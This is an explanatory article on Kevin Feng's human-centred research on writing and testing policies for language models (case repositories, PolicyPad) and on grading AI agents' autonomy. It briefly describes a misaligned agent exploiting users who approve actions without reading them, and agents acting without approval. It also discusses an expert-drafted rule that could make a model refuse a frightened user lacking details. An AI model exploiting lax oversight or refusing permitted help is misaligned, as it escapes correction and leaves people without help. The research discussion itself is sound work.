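# K. J. Kevin Feng's research on human-centered specification and governance of AI

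## Feng's research, the Social Futures Lab and pluralistic alignment

K. J. Kevin Feng is a researcher in human-computer interaction at the University of Washington in Seattle. He studies who writes the rules that guide the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He also studies how much AI agents should do without their users. An AI agent is a software system in which one or more AI models take actions in an environment. Both subjects belong to sociotechnical safety, which studies how AI risks arise from models together with the people, institutions and interfaces around them. Technical alignment instead tries to make the model itself do what its makers intend, through training, testing or inspection. Nearly all of Feng's papers have several authors, so credit for the ideas is shared.

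Feng graduated in computer science from Princeton in 2021, then began doctoral study in the University of Washington's Department of Human Centered Design & Engineering. The biography on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Kevin Feng* page lists a Herbold Fellowship (2022), a grant from OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program (2023), and internships and part-time research jobs at the Allen Institute for AI and Microsoft Research. In an earlier biography from the institute, Feng explains his motive by observing that people with a stake in a system are "increasingly at risk of agency loss from black-boxed but powerful technologies", meaning technologies whose workings they cannot see.

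He first pursued that worry in work on social media, in an essay for the Knight Institute on letting users teach a feed what to show them. His co-authors were David McDonald, a professor in his department, and Amy X. Zhang, a computer scientist who heads the university's Social Futures Lab. McDonald, Zhang or both co-wrote most of the papers since 2023 listed on his dblp bibliography page, *K. J. Kevin Feng*.

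It is unclear whether Feng has finished his doctorate. The department's news page (HCDE, 2026) lists no dissertation defense or new post for him through November 20, 2026, but it mostly covers papers, grants and press mentions and might not include either. Its entries for April, May and July 2026 still list his papers as the department's own. The April entry includes a Best Paper Award at CHI, the main conference in his field, for Cocoa, a tool that lets people plan and carry out work alongside an AI agent.

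### How a written policy reaches a model

In *Policy Prototyping for LLMs*, Feng, Cheong and colleagues (2024) define an LLM policy as text that describes acceptable and unacceptable model behavior, with any context and definitions it needs. This meaning is distinct from public policy and from a "policy" in reinforcement learning, which is a system's rule for choosing its next action. A developer can apply an LLM policy by giving it to the model as instructions or by training the model on it.

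Instruction usually means a system prompt, which is text that the developer places before the user's conversation and the model processes with every message. The model itself doesn't change. A developer who adds a line to the policy can see within minutes how the answers shift, and Feng's group later built on this speed. But the model may not follow the prompt, because how closely it does so depends on how its makers trained it.

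Training takes more resources and changes the model more deeply. The best-known example is Anthropic's constitution. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, describes a method in which the model drafts an answer, criticizes it against a written principle and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and those comparisons provide the reward for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's early constitution was a list of short principles, while the version it published in January 2026 is a long document that explains its reasoning.

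OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, public since 2024, which covers matters such as which instruction the model should follow when a developer and a user disagree. OpenAI also trains reasoning models on the text of its safety specifications so that they work through the relevant rule before answering, a method it calls deliberative alignment. *PolicyPad* (2025), a later paper from Feng's group, places deliberative alignment among the techniques that benefit from or require a written policy.

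Company staff wrote most of both documents, although the models that follow them serve people who disagree about a great deal.

### Pluralistic alignment and a constitution from the public

The standard way to train a chatbot on human feedback is to collect people's choices between answers and fit the model to the aggregate, so minority views tend to disappear into the average. Pluralistic alignment is the effort to make AI systems reflect the differing values of many people instead. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), distinguished three forms of it. Suppose that somebody asks a model whether eating meat is wrong:

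- An *Overton-pluralistic* model lays out the range of reasonable answers in a single reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the span of opinion that a society treats as acceptable.
- A *steerably pluralistic* model answers from a particular standpoint, say that of a devout Jain, when somebody asks it to.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of that population says no, so do about 70% of the model's replies.

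These three all describe a model's outputs. They leave open who should write the model's rules and by what procedure, which is what Feng's group has focused on. A committee could in principle write a policy that requires any of the three.

Collective Constitutional AI is the best-known attempt to let the public write the principles an AI model is trained on. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues at Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project recruited a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans. On Polis, an online platform for mapping opinion, participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and added their own. The researchers turned the well-supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. In their 2024 paper, this model showed less social bias than one trained on the developer's own principles and did equally well on language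 and mathematics. It had not been obvious that public input could shape a working model without making it worse at other things.

Feng and colleagues accepted the aim of Collective Constitutional AI but objected to its sequence. Participants contribute at the start and may see no effect until the company has trained, tested and released the model, so someone whose rule doesn't work as intended has no chance to fix it. Feng and colleagues proposed policy prototyping, in which a small group drafts a policy while repeatedly testing a model that follows it. They offered it as a complement to Collective Constitutional AI, and nine experts in a video call are no substitute for a national sample.

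### Adapting a model as designers' work

An earlier project had already let people who do not build models write a model's instructions. Feng, Q. Vera Liao, Zhang, McDonald and other colleagues posted *Canvil* in January 2024 and presented it at CHI in 2025. They began with 12 designers on product teams, who wanted design needs to shape the model's behavior and the model's behavior to inform the design. At the time, engineers often decided that behavior separately.

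The team then built Canvil, a widget inside the design program Figma. Designers use it to write a system prompt, try the adapted model on sample inputs, and bring the results into their interface on the same canvas. Seventeen designers used it in six groups and revised prompts and interfaces together. A study of that size can show that designers are able to do this work and find it useful, but not that the products behave better as a result.

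Policy prototyping looks much like Canvil with a policy document in place of a screen design, but *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* credits the general tradition of design prototyping and does not cite Canvil.

### Case repositories

The work on written policies began in earnest with an OpenAI grant. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in setting rules for AI democratically. OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Feng, Quan Ze (Jim) Chen, Inyoung Cheong, the attorney King Xia and Zhang won one of the ten grants with a proposal that borrowed from case law.

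Feng explained the problem in *Collective Alignment* (2024), a talk on OpenAI's forum. A policy might tell a model to consider both sides of controversial political issues. A user might then ask where the Green Party stands on carbon emission rules compared with the New Democrats, the Liberals and the Conservatives. With four Canadian parties to compare, "both sides" is meaningless, a flaw that appears only when the policy is applied to a question.

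Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, based their remedy on the common law, where general norms develop from judges' decisions in particular disputes. They proposed collecting cases, each pairing an example question to a model with judgments about which kinds of answer would be appropriate. A model could then use the most similar cases, as well as general rules, to answer a new question.

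In one of their cases, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of users across the United States asks what its legal strategy should include. The games are free, with small in-game purchases, and the company also runs ads and sells user data, as its terms of service disclose. An instruction to be harmless does not help a model much in choosing how to respond. It could show a content warning, refuse and recommend a professional, sketch general considerations, cite specific statutes such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or ask whether the games are meant for children. The researchers had seen all five styles in OpenAI's models and made each into a template.

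Legal experts then discussed which templates they would accept and what their verdict depended on. For this case, they wanted to know whether the company operates in states with a privacy law, whether minors play, what kind of data it collects, how the terms of service are worded, and whether the ad providers collect data too. The team gave GPT-4 the case and one of these dimensions and asked it for variants. For the ad providers, GPT-4 wrote one variant in which they collect no data, one in which they collect data but keep it to themselves, and one in which they share it with the company. Everything else stays roughly the same, so a reader can see whether that single fact changes the right answer.

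In the last step, members of the public rate each of the five responses from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, possible harm to themselves, and possible harm to others who ask the same thing. They can also repair variants that make no sense. Each case, together with its judgments, then becomes a precedent.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares alignment with legal reasoning, argues that case-based methods are appealing because people can often agree about a particular case when they cannot agree on a principle or on what it means. (Its author has since begun collaborating with the researchers whose case-based method it discusses, so this is a sympathetic reading.) Feng and colleagues wanted judgments on cases to correct the principles and the principles to inform those judgments. Philosophers, following John Rawls, call the settled result reflective equilibrium. The University of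 Washington team says on the project's web page that it wants to supplement constitutions, not replace them.

The weak point of this approach is its authority. On the project page, the team concedes that some differences over values are irreconcilable, but argues that people can accept a decision they dislike if they regard the process as legitimate. Elections and juries may confer that legitimacy, but it is much less clear that paid crowd workers filling in rating scales do, and the team called its crowdsourcing only an initial step. At the OpenAI talk, a family physician in the audience pointed out that whoever picks the cases also has power over the result. Feng agreed that the selection needs care and suggested letting a representative group propose and vote on the starting cases.

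*Case Repositories* describes a process but does not test whether a model with precedents behaves better than one without. Chen, Feng and colleagues addressed part of that question a year later in *SPICA* (2024), a method that uses the values of different groups to choose which example scenarios to show a model. Participants rated its results somewhat higher than those of a method that chose examples by similarity alone.

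### When should a model give legal advice?

The workshops behind the repository also produced a separate study, "(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But..." (2024), by Cheong, Xia, Feng, Chen and Zhang, on when and why a language model should give people legal advice. Twenty legal experts met online in August 2023, in six groups of three or four. Most were practicing lawyers in the United States and Britain, and two were law students. The workshops started from 33 cases, many from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice and others from case law and case studies that Xia knew. The experts were to call a type of response appropriate if they had no concerns about the asker relying on it.

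The experts' reasons fell into four categories: the user's identity and behavior, the type of question, the AI system's capabilities, and the answers' effects on society. In general, they wanted a model to help people find the right questions and the relevant information without giving a definitive legal judgment. That still allows substantive help. In one case, a tenant has let someone stay as a favor. The guest has stayed past the lease's 72-hour limit, owes money and has hit the tenant, who is considering a lawyer but also cheaper options. Only telling the tenant to consult a professional would be of almost no help.

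The experts also raised problems that better answers would not solve: American states restrict who may practice law, conversations with a chatbot are not covered by a lawyer's duty of confidentiality, and it is unsettled who is liable when the advice is wrong. These findings have probably held up better than the rest, because the response templates came from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and any judgment about what a model can do dates from that generation. Some participants worried about AI automating skilled work, and lawyers have a stake in what counts as legal advice. Their points about confidentiality may still be right, but these interests are a reason to consult tenants and small-business owners as well.

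### What the Social Futures Lab contributed

Zhang's lab studied how online communities govern themselves before it worked on language models. Her research draws on the design of offline public institutions and communities to make platforms "more democratic instead of top-down", as the university's Allen School put it (2025). For example, PolicyKit, which Zhang published with Grant Hugh and Michael Bernstein in 2020, lets members of an online community write their own governance procedures, such as a vote or a randomly chosen jury, as short programs. The software then carries them out on platforms like Slack and Reddit. Members can change the procedures by the same means.

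PolicyKit and policies for chatbots are similar in that the people who live under the rules write them in a form that software can act on. *Case Repositories* does not cite PolicyKit, however, so the similarity may not reflect influence. The paper does cite other work from the lab. It proposes using Goldilocks, a method by Chen, Daniel Weld and Zhang for recording how uncertain crowd workers are about their ratings, and it refers to an earlier paper in which Chen and Zhang used precedents to align human and AI judgments. The lab also hosted the project.

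The group's expert workshops left open how much say experts should have. At the OpenAI talk, the company's Teddy Lee said that mental health experts may know best how to encourage a given outcome but may not be the right people to decide which outcomes are desirable. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) separates these roles by having the public set the objectives and experts write the rules to meet them. ML Anthology's *Feng, Kevin* page lists Feng as third of the paper's seven authors. He also co-wrote the *Democracy Levels* framework (2025) with thirteen others. It grades how far an organization has handed decisions about AI over to a democratic process.

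In *Policy Prototyping for LLMs*, Feng and colleagues criticize both Collective Constitutional AI and their own earlier method, case repositories, for separating public input from changes to the model. In both methods, people give their input in one place and somebody else adjusts the model in another. The lawyers consulted in 2023, for example, could explain what was wrong with a response but could not rewrite the rule and ask the model again.

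## Drafting and testing rules for model behavior with experts

A rule such as "always ask about the user's safety" could make a chatbot more careful, or it could make the chatbot ask too many questions in every conversation. Lawyers or clinicians can't find out which without trying the rule on a model.

Public policy has the same problem. Some policymakers had already borrowed prototyping from designers, who build a rough version of a product so that people can find its faults while changes are still easy to make. Laws are hard to prototype because their effects may take years to appear. Feng and colleagues argued that prototyping suits LLM policies much better, because a new system prompt takes effect at once and a group can revise a rule several times in one meeting.

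### Nineteen workshops with clinicians

The idea came from watching OpenAI write a policy with experts. From January to April 2024, the company and a small group of outside researchers, including Feng's team, held 19 online workshops with nine mental health clinicians to write rules for how a model should answer questions about mental health. The 2024 paper left out the company's name and the subject, but both appear in *PolicyPad*, which Feng wrote with Tzu-Sheng Kuo, Zhang and three others.

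All nine clinicians worked in the United States, and eight held doctorates in clinical psychology. OpenAI and its data partners recruited and paid them, and OpenAI or one of its collaborators set each agenda. In the early weeks the clinicians mostly sorted example questions into categories. Later they drafted rules, merged similar ones in a shared spreadsheet and voted on them.

The clinicians had no model that followed their rules. For example, they wrote a rule against minimizing a user's feelings because one of them thought that this technique can help in a clinic but would be hard for a model to get right. They never saw how the rule changed a model's answers. Another clinician worried that a rule that sounds good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". The clinicians had internet access throughout and could have tried their rules on a public chatbot, but the researchers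 never saw anyone do so. Perhaps the activities kept the clinicians too busy, or they didn't know how to set a system prompt.

They also spent a lot of time on wording. Several clinicians regretted this afterwards, and the facilitators thought a language model could do most of the polishing later if the experts supplied the substance.

The discussion improved when the group had scenarios, which were example conversations between a user and a model. After reading one about a user with dark thoughts, a clinician wanted the model to ask how severe the thoughts were, how long the person had felt this way and what support they had. A second clinician suggested asking the user to rate their safety from zero to 10. A third wanted the model to also ask whether the user could afford therapy, and to suggest community services if they couldn't.

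The clinicians also valued working together live, and the researchers saw them settle many disagreements quickly. But experts can produce a usable policy without drafting it live. In *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), one legal expert wrote a draft alone and then refined it in exchanges with others, and the policy was careful enough for generating synthetic data.

From these observations the researchers developed a cycle for drafting a policy:

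1. The group reads a few scenarios to see how a model currently behaves.
2. It agrees on heuristics, which are short tests of a good policy, such as whether the rules draw on real professional practice.
3. It drafts policy statements.
4. It tries out a policy-informed model, meaning one instructed to follow the draft, on the scenarios. Problems lead to new scenarios, heuristics or statements, and the cycle starts again.

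The result is deliberately rough. A company would still have to turn it into a finished document, with polished wording, examples and legal approval.

### One rule's path through PolicyPad

PolicyPad, the tool the later paper is named after, looks like a shared online document with a private panel beside it. Clinicians in the OpenAI workshops tried three early versions and repeatedly asked for closer links between the policy text and the tests. The researchers demonstrate the tool with an invented policy on financial advice.

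A group member opens a scenario in her private panel and notices that the model gives advice without mentioning its limits. She flags the answer and types the scenario's title into the shared document, where it appears as a button that glows orange for everyone. Someone drafts a statement telling the model to use cautious, neutral language and to disclose its limits briefly, early in the conversation. The group can keep the draft in a block that they can read but the model ignores. Once they agree on the statement, they move it into the policy and save.

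PolicyPad then generates a new answer for every scenario under the revised policy and keeps the old answers for comparison. A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, checks the policy against the heuristics, and the group can overrule the model's assessment.

If the new answer still leaves the disclosure until the end, the group can enlarge the scenario so that everyone sees it, then move the disclosure to the top of the answer themselves. o4-mini analyzes the edit and proposes a policy statement that would push the model toward an answer like the edited one. If the group accepts the statement, it becomes part of the policy. Anyone can then continue the conversation as the user to see whether the rule still works.

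The answers come from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to which PolicyPad gives the draft as a system prompt. The researchers chose this model because it had no behavior policy trained into it apart from basic guardrails.

### What the experts wrote

The team tried PolicyPad with 22 experts, ten in mental health and twelve in law, in eight groups of two to four. Five of the mental health experts had also attended the OpenAI workshops. Each group spent 25 minutes drafting one part of a policy with PolicyPad and 25 minutes drafting another part with a simpler baseline system. One part covered conversational tone and the other guardrails, the firm limits on what the model may do. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the systems and their pairing with the two parts, so that practice or an easier topic would not favor either system.

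The baseline had the same editor and the same model in a side panel, but not the built-in scenarios, heuristics or suggested statements.

The main measure was novelty. A statement counted as novel if it added something to the existing policies, which were the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and the principles from the group's earlier study of legal advice. The experts wrote 40 novel statements with PolicyPad (51.9% of their total) and 10 with the baseline (18.2%). These percentages imply totals of about 77 and 55 statements, so the groups also wrote more with PolicyPad.

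Afterwards, each group rated policies written by another group in its field. Scores for covering important considerations and for agreement centered on 4 out of 5 with both systems and did not differ significantly between them.

Many of the new statements concern when to send a user to a professional. One mental health group let the model offer empathy and reassurance, but wanted a human therapist to take over once the conversation required a treatment such as exposure and response prevention for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A law group wanted the model to answer "what can I do" questions and leave "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. Another wanted the model to send users to a professional if they want to share confidential information.

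Other statements are based on professional routines. Two mental health groups wanted the model to use motivational interviewing, a counseling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change, but to stop using it when somebody is at high risk. A third wanted the model to give hotline details in a crisis with little other text. Three groups, two of them made up of lawyers, told the model to warn users early that the conversation isn't confidential or that confidentiality has limits.

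Both professions also wanted the model to ask more questions before helping. One law group required it to know the user's jurisdiction before giving a full answer. A mental health group wanted it to ask how long the problem had lasted, how distressing it was and what the person had already tried.

### How much the comparison shows

The gap in novelty is large, but PolicyPad differed from the baseline in several ways, and it is unclear from the study which differences mattered. The groups accepted every statement that o4-mini suggested. One participant liked the suggestions even when they were slightly off, because they led to ideas for other statements. The experts' edits prompted each suggestion, so the ideas were partly theirs, but o4-mini may have contributed substantially to some of the 40 novel statements.

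The heuristics are another possible cause. One was a reminder for experts to draw on real professional practice, and it started a discussion of motivational interviewing in three of the four mental health groups. The same reminder on a sheet of paper might have had much of the same effect in the baseline.

Judging novelty was also difficult. GPT-4.1 first screened the statements with three differently worded prompts and kept only those it judged novel all three times. Two members of the research team then judged the remaining statements. Their initial agreement was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They resolved all but two cases by discussion and counted those two as not novel. The strict screening probably lowered the totals for both systems. The researchers do not report hiding from the judges which system produced each statement.

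Novel rules can also be bad. One law group told the model not to help if it couldn't obtain essential details such as the date of the offense, the location and the user's legal status, which could turn away a frightened person who doesn't know the answers. Rules that send people to professionals also raise a conflict of interest, because professionals wrote them. The researchers suggest that experts who fear replacement can write guardrails that keep a model from imitating them. This gives experts some say over their future, but it's also a reason to ask patients and clients whether a referral would help them.

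The peer ratings are inconclusive because colleagues with similar training liked nearly everything. Such approval may also be a weak guide to whether a rule is useful. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) had seven mental health experts write the rules for the public's goals. The experts' initial personal support for a rule had a slight negative correlation, averaging −0.17, with how useful the rule was for judging whether a model's answers met the goals. The experts also rated each rule's importance after working through its likely effect on every goal, and those ratings had a positive correlation of 0.29 with usefulness. Both correlations are weak and the test used only 65 answers, but the results fit the basic argument for policy prototyping, that people should examine what a rule does before they endorse it.

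In the PolicyPad sessions, experts could see the model's answers change in the ways they wanted, but the study did not measure whether users were better off, which would be a stronger test. It also applied the policies to one model, now an old one, and only through a system prompt. Training on the same text could produce different behavior.

### Did the rules reach ChatGPT?

It is unclear whether any rule from the 2024 workshops reached a product. OpenAI doesn't mention the workshops in its *Model Release Notes* (2026), which describe changes to the Model Spec through August 2026, or in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains how the company writes the document. In the second, OpenAI says that dozens of people have contributed text, anyone at the company can propose changes, and a broad set of internal stakeholders approves the final version.

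OpenAI has consulted clinicians on a larger scale since then. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, more than 170 experts in psychiatry, psychology and medicine took part in its October 2025 changes to ChatGPT, and outside experts reviewed over 1,800 answers.

Some of the experts' concerns overlap with what OpenAI already does. OpenAI writes in *Helping people when they need it most* that it trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, including the 988 hotline in the United States. Less urgent conversations leave more to judgment. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that ChatGPT can guide people to a mental health professional "when appropriate". The experts tried to spell out in their statements when that is.

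The policies used in the novelty comparison have also changed. The Model Spec had already addressed both fields in general terms, with rules titled "Provide information without giving regulated advice" and "Support users in mental health discussions" (listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). In October 2025, OpenAI extended the guidance on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania, and in August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The release notes for these changes mention neither confidentiality warnings nor the opening questions the experts wanted. Anthropic's 2023 constitution is also out of date. Some of the 40 statements might therefore not count as novel today.

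### Is policy prototyping pluralistic?

In 2024, Feng and colleagues used "pluralistic alignment" in a paper's title and presented policy prototyping as a way to achieve it. *PolicyPad* describes the work as co-design with domain experts, using the term to mean drawing on collaborators' expertise to make something. Participatory design has stronger political commitments: democratic legitimacy, a redistribution of power and a long relationship with the people involved.

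What they did is better described as co-design. To take part, experts needed at least two years of work with clients and an advanced degree, finished or in progress. Twenty of the 22 lived in the United States. Nobody took part as a patient or client.

Experts rarely challenged others in their own group, perhaps to be polite to new colleagues. The differences between groups were much clearer. Some mental health experts accepted a model that acts like a therapist as a stopgap for people facing long waits, while others objected. Some wanted generic answers until the model had assessed the user, and others wanted its empathy to match the user's distress.

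The lawyers broadly agreed that a model shouldn't act like a lawyer, but disagreed about whether it should suggest legal steps. The legal experts in the group's 2023 workshops had all opposed such suggestions. A policy may therefore depend a good deal on which three people write it, and this can be hard to see when those three agree easily in a session.

For disagreements like these, the researchers suggest further sessions with scenarios that target the disputed point. To involve many more people, they propose tiered citizens' assemblies, in which local groups deliberate in parallel and a regional or national assembly combines their results. Parents worried about AI companions, or workers whose employers expect them to use AI, could draft policies this way. The organizers could then use a platform such as Polis to combine these drafts with the experts' policies.

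Local groups would keep the live discussion that the clinicians valued. Combining conflicting policies is the hard part, and the researchers have not yet tried it. If the national assembly keeps only what every group accepts, minority views disappear, much as they do when a developer averages people's ratings.

It may help to ask the public about goals first and leave the rules until later. Konya and colleagues found that at least 96% of the public supported each set of goals, compared with 76% for a mental health policy from an earlier, similar process. They suspect that people who disagree about what works can still agree on what they want. However, their method was designed to find shared goals, and they left conflicting goals to future research.

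### Where policy drafting fits in a model's development

The group drafting a policy needs a model that behaves roughly as it will for users, so *PolicyPad* places policy prototyping after basic alignment training. By then, developers have taught the model to follow instructions, trained it on human feedback, added simple guardrails and run automated red-teaming, in which software searches for prompts that make the model misbehave.

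Drafting should come before stages that draw on the policy, such as deliberative alignment and manual red-teaming, in which people try to make the model fail. A contradiction is easier to fix in a document than in a trained model. The researchers also recommend regular sessions as policies change, and suggest that bodies such as the American Psychological Association could host them.

A trained model may not follow a policy even if the policy was well tested. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Training can lag behind the text, and a model can learn to give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI says deliberative alignment helps with this but is "not a complete solution". A drafting session with a system prompt can't detect that kind of failure because the session takes place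 before training.

Somebody therefore has to test the finished model against the policy as well. OpenAI has released a set of scenarios for checking its models against the Model Spec, and outside experts can help design such tests. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), a university team building a teaching chatbot developed its evaluation criteria with pedagogy experts. The team then combined the experts' input with developers' judgments and scores from a language model.

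## An agent's autonomy as a design decision

The rules that clinicians and lawyers drafted in PolicyPad cover what a chatbot says. An AI agent can also edit files, run code and buy things, so its developer has to decide how often it should stop and involve the user. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy without changing its capabilities or environment, so even a highly capable agent can be designed to involve the user often.

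This follows partly from how they define autonomy. In the essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, an agent's autonomy is the extent to which its developer designed it to operate without user involvement. An agent that could finish a task alone but has to consult its user before every action therefore has low autonomy.

### Autonomy and agency

The essay distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. "Intention" means anything that prompts an action, so that the word can apply to software. An agent's agency depends on its tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

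An agent has low agency but high autonomy if its only tool is a calculator and it runs continuously in the background, processing large numbers of calculations without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

Developers therefore have two ways to limit an agent. If they worry that it might delete a database, they can remove its access or make it ask before deleting anything. Removing access works even if nobody is watching, while making it ask works only if the person who answers pays attention.

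### Five roles for the user

The essay takes one imaginary agent through five designs. The agent has a frontier model that can operate a computer, tools for browsing, running code and writing documents, and a computer that it shares with the user. The user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022. Only the user's role changes:

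1. As an *operator*, the user plans the work. The agent suggests search queries, summarizes reports on request and offers code completions when the user analyzes data. It takes no action unless the user requests or approves it. The difficulty is that small jobs can contain decisions that belong to the user, such as which data source to trust, and the agent has to notice them.
2. As a *collaborator*, the user plans together with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and they divide the steps. In the example, the user keeps the hypotheses and data analysis and hands over the reading. The user can change the agent's work or take over at any time, for instance if it starts inventing references. Handovers can go badly, and new users don't yet know which tasks to delegate.
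3. As a *consultant*, the user gives expertise and preferences to an agent that plans and does most of the work. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to edit the work or take over. If the agent asks at the wrong time, or asks things the user can't answer well, the consultation is of little use.
4. As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something like a password or wants permission for a consequential action. The agent plans alone. It picks a format for the report and asks the user to confirm it, whereas a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report. Users may start approving things without reading them, and a misaligned agent, whose aims conflict with the user's, could exploit this.
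5. As an *observer*, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but nothing else. The agent plans everything, works around obstacles and delivers a finished report. Small errors can compound over many steps because nobody can correct them.

Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, such as simulations, and for material so complex that a user's involvement would worsen the result. They don't treat a higher level as better. Level 1 suits high-stakes expert work and people learning a skill, while level 4 suits tasks with many low-stakes decisions.

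They also placed real products on the scale as of June 2025, with Microsoft Copilot at level 1, Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. These placements may well be out of date.

The example makes it plausible that one model could support all five designs, but it is less clear that a developer can hold an agent to the chosen level. A level 4 agent has to recognize which actions are consequential before it can ask about them, and the essay concedes that this may be hard to do reliably. An agent that misses consequential actions will act without approval more often than its developer intended. So capability still affects an agent's autonomy in practice, even if the developer chooses the design.

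### Other ways to grade autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, start from the tasks an agent can perform and adapt their autonomy scale from the levels of driving automation. At A.1 a system can do a single automated task, at A.3 it can do most tasks but relies on a person's input for critical decisions, and at A.5 it can do everything without oversight.

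On Feng and colleagues' scale, a strong coding agent that has to consult its user before each edit has low autonomy. It is hard to place on the other scale, because the definitions there combine ability with oversight, and this agent could do most of the work independently but its developer doesn't let it.

The two papers are closer on agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's effect on the world separately and call it "efficacy". It depends on how much the agent can change and how consequential its environment is. Like agency, efficacy depends heavily on the agent's tools.

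Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare several such scales in *Defining AI Agents* and observe that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Their comparison also shows how easily people could confuse the scales. "Consultant" is level 2 and refers to the AI in a scale by Morris and colleagues, but it is level 3 and refers to the user in the essay's scale.

Another approach is to assess an agent's autonomy from its code, without running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. AutoGen has a setting that determines whether an agent seeks human input after every step, only when deciding whether to stop, or never. Three researchers scored each application on this and four other attributes, including the actions it can take and the environment it runs in. Seven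 of the ten applications received the highest autonomy score for human involvement. The researchers' scores agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.64, but poorly on actions, with a kappa of 0.30.

Code inspection is cheap and safe, and it seems to fit the essay's idea of autonomy well because it examines the design directly. But it can't show what happens between an agent and its user. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They think the answer might depend on which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check and propose a test that includes a user.

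### Does assisted evaluation measure autonomy?

They call the test assisted evaluation. It is a sketch, and the essay reports no trial of it:

1. The evaluator chooses a success threshold and runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches the threshold, it is level 5.
2. If it falls short, a standby user joins in and gives approvals and rejections, as at level 4. The user can be a person or another AI.
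3. If that isn't enough, the user becomes more involved in each round, first as a consultant, then as a collaborator and finally as an operator.
4. When the agent passes, the evaluator uses a log of the user's involvement to assign a level.

Five rounds could be expensive, so an evaluator can start at the level they expect and move up or down from there.

Suppose that the threshold is 80%. A developer tests an agent, then replaces its model with a stronger one and leaves the interface alone. The scores below are invented:

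| Agent | Alone | With approvals | With consultation | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62% | 74% | 85% | Level 3 |
| Stronger model | 83% | not needed | not needed | Level 5 |

The agent moves from level 3 to level 5 although its design hasn't changed. The rating therefore seems to measure capability, which the essay was meant to keep separate from autonomy. The rating also depends on the threshold. The original agent would be level 4 at 70% and level 5 at 60%.

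I think the evaluation's procedure doesn't match its aim. Feng and colleagues write that an evaluation should measure how much involvement an agent *requests*, but their procedure finds the least involvement it *needs*. A capable agent may request help it doesn't need, and they use this kind of agent to explain low autonomy.

Conversely, a weak agent that gives its user only an off-switch is level 5 by design. If it fails on its own, the user can't help it, so it fails every round and gets no rating.

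Feng and colleagues could answer that the stronger agent would never score 83% alone if its design really required consultation, because it would stop to ask a question, get no answer and fail the task. This is a good answer for agents that wait, but the difference between agents that wait and agents that don't can be small. In AutoGen, an agent that always seeks human input will normally wait for it, but may continue after a delay if the developer has added an automatic reply. Assisted evaluation could rate these two agents very differently, which seems right because only one of them needs a person present.

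They could also defend the rating as a useful warning. The essay proposes the test partly to help developers apply for an autonomy certificate, a third-party document that would cap an agent's autonomy level. A certifier would want to know that an agent can now succeed without its user, even if the interface is the same. But this describes what the agent can do, so it needs a different name from autonomy as the essay defines it.

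Keeping a willing user available in every round might match the definition more closely. The evaluator would record what the agent asks for, whether it waits for an answer and what it does after a refusal. A stronger model might still get a higher rating if it decides for itself when to ask and asks less often, but that rating would reflect a real change in the agent's behavior toward its user.

### When the user is another AI

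A low autonomy level doesn't guarantee that a person is involved. The essay defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. In one of its examples, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot calls on a specialized medical agent, which makes the chatbot that agent's user. If the medical agent is level 1, it does nothing without its operator, but that operator is the chatbot. The person may have no part in the work after asking the question.

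Some existing systems work similarly. In two of the applications that Cihon and colleagues inspected, one sub-agent required a human, but the sub-agents doing the work did not. Looking for a human somewhere in the system could therefore mislead someone about how much oversight there is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale has the same problem, since they also allow an AI to direct an agent.

The broad definition makes sense for engineers who need to know how agents will work together. For human oversight, somebody would have to trace the requests back to a person and rate the whole system by what that person does. The definition also complicates assisted evaluation, because if the standby user is a very capable AI, it may do much of the difficult work, and the rating will partly reflect the helper's ability.

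### Cocoa and the shared plan

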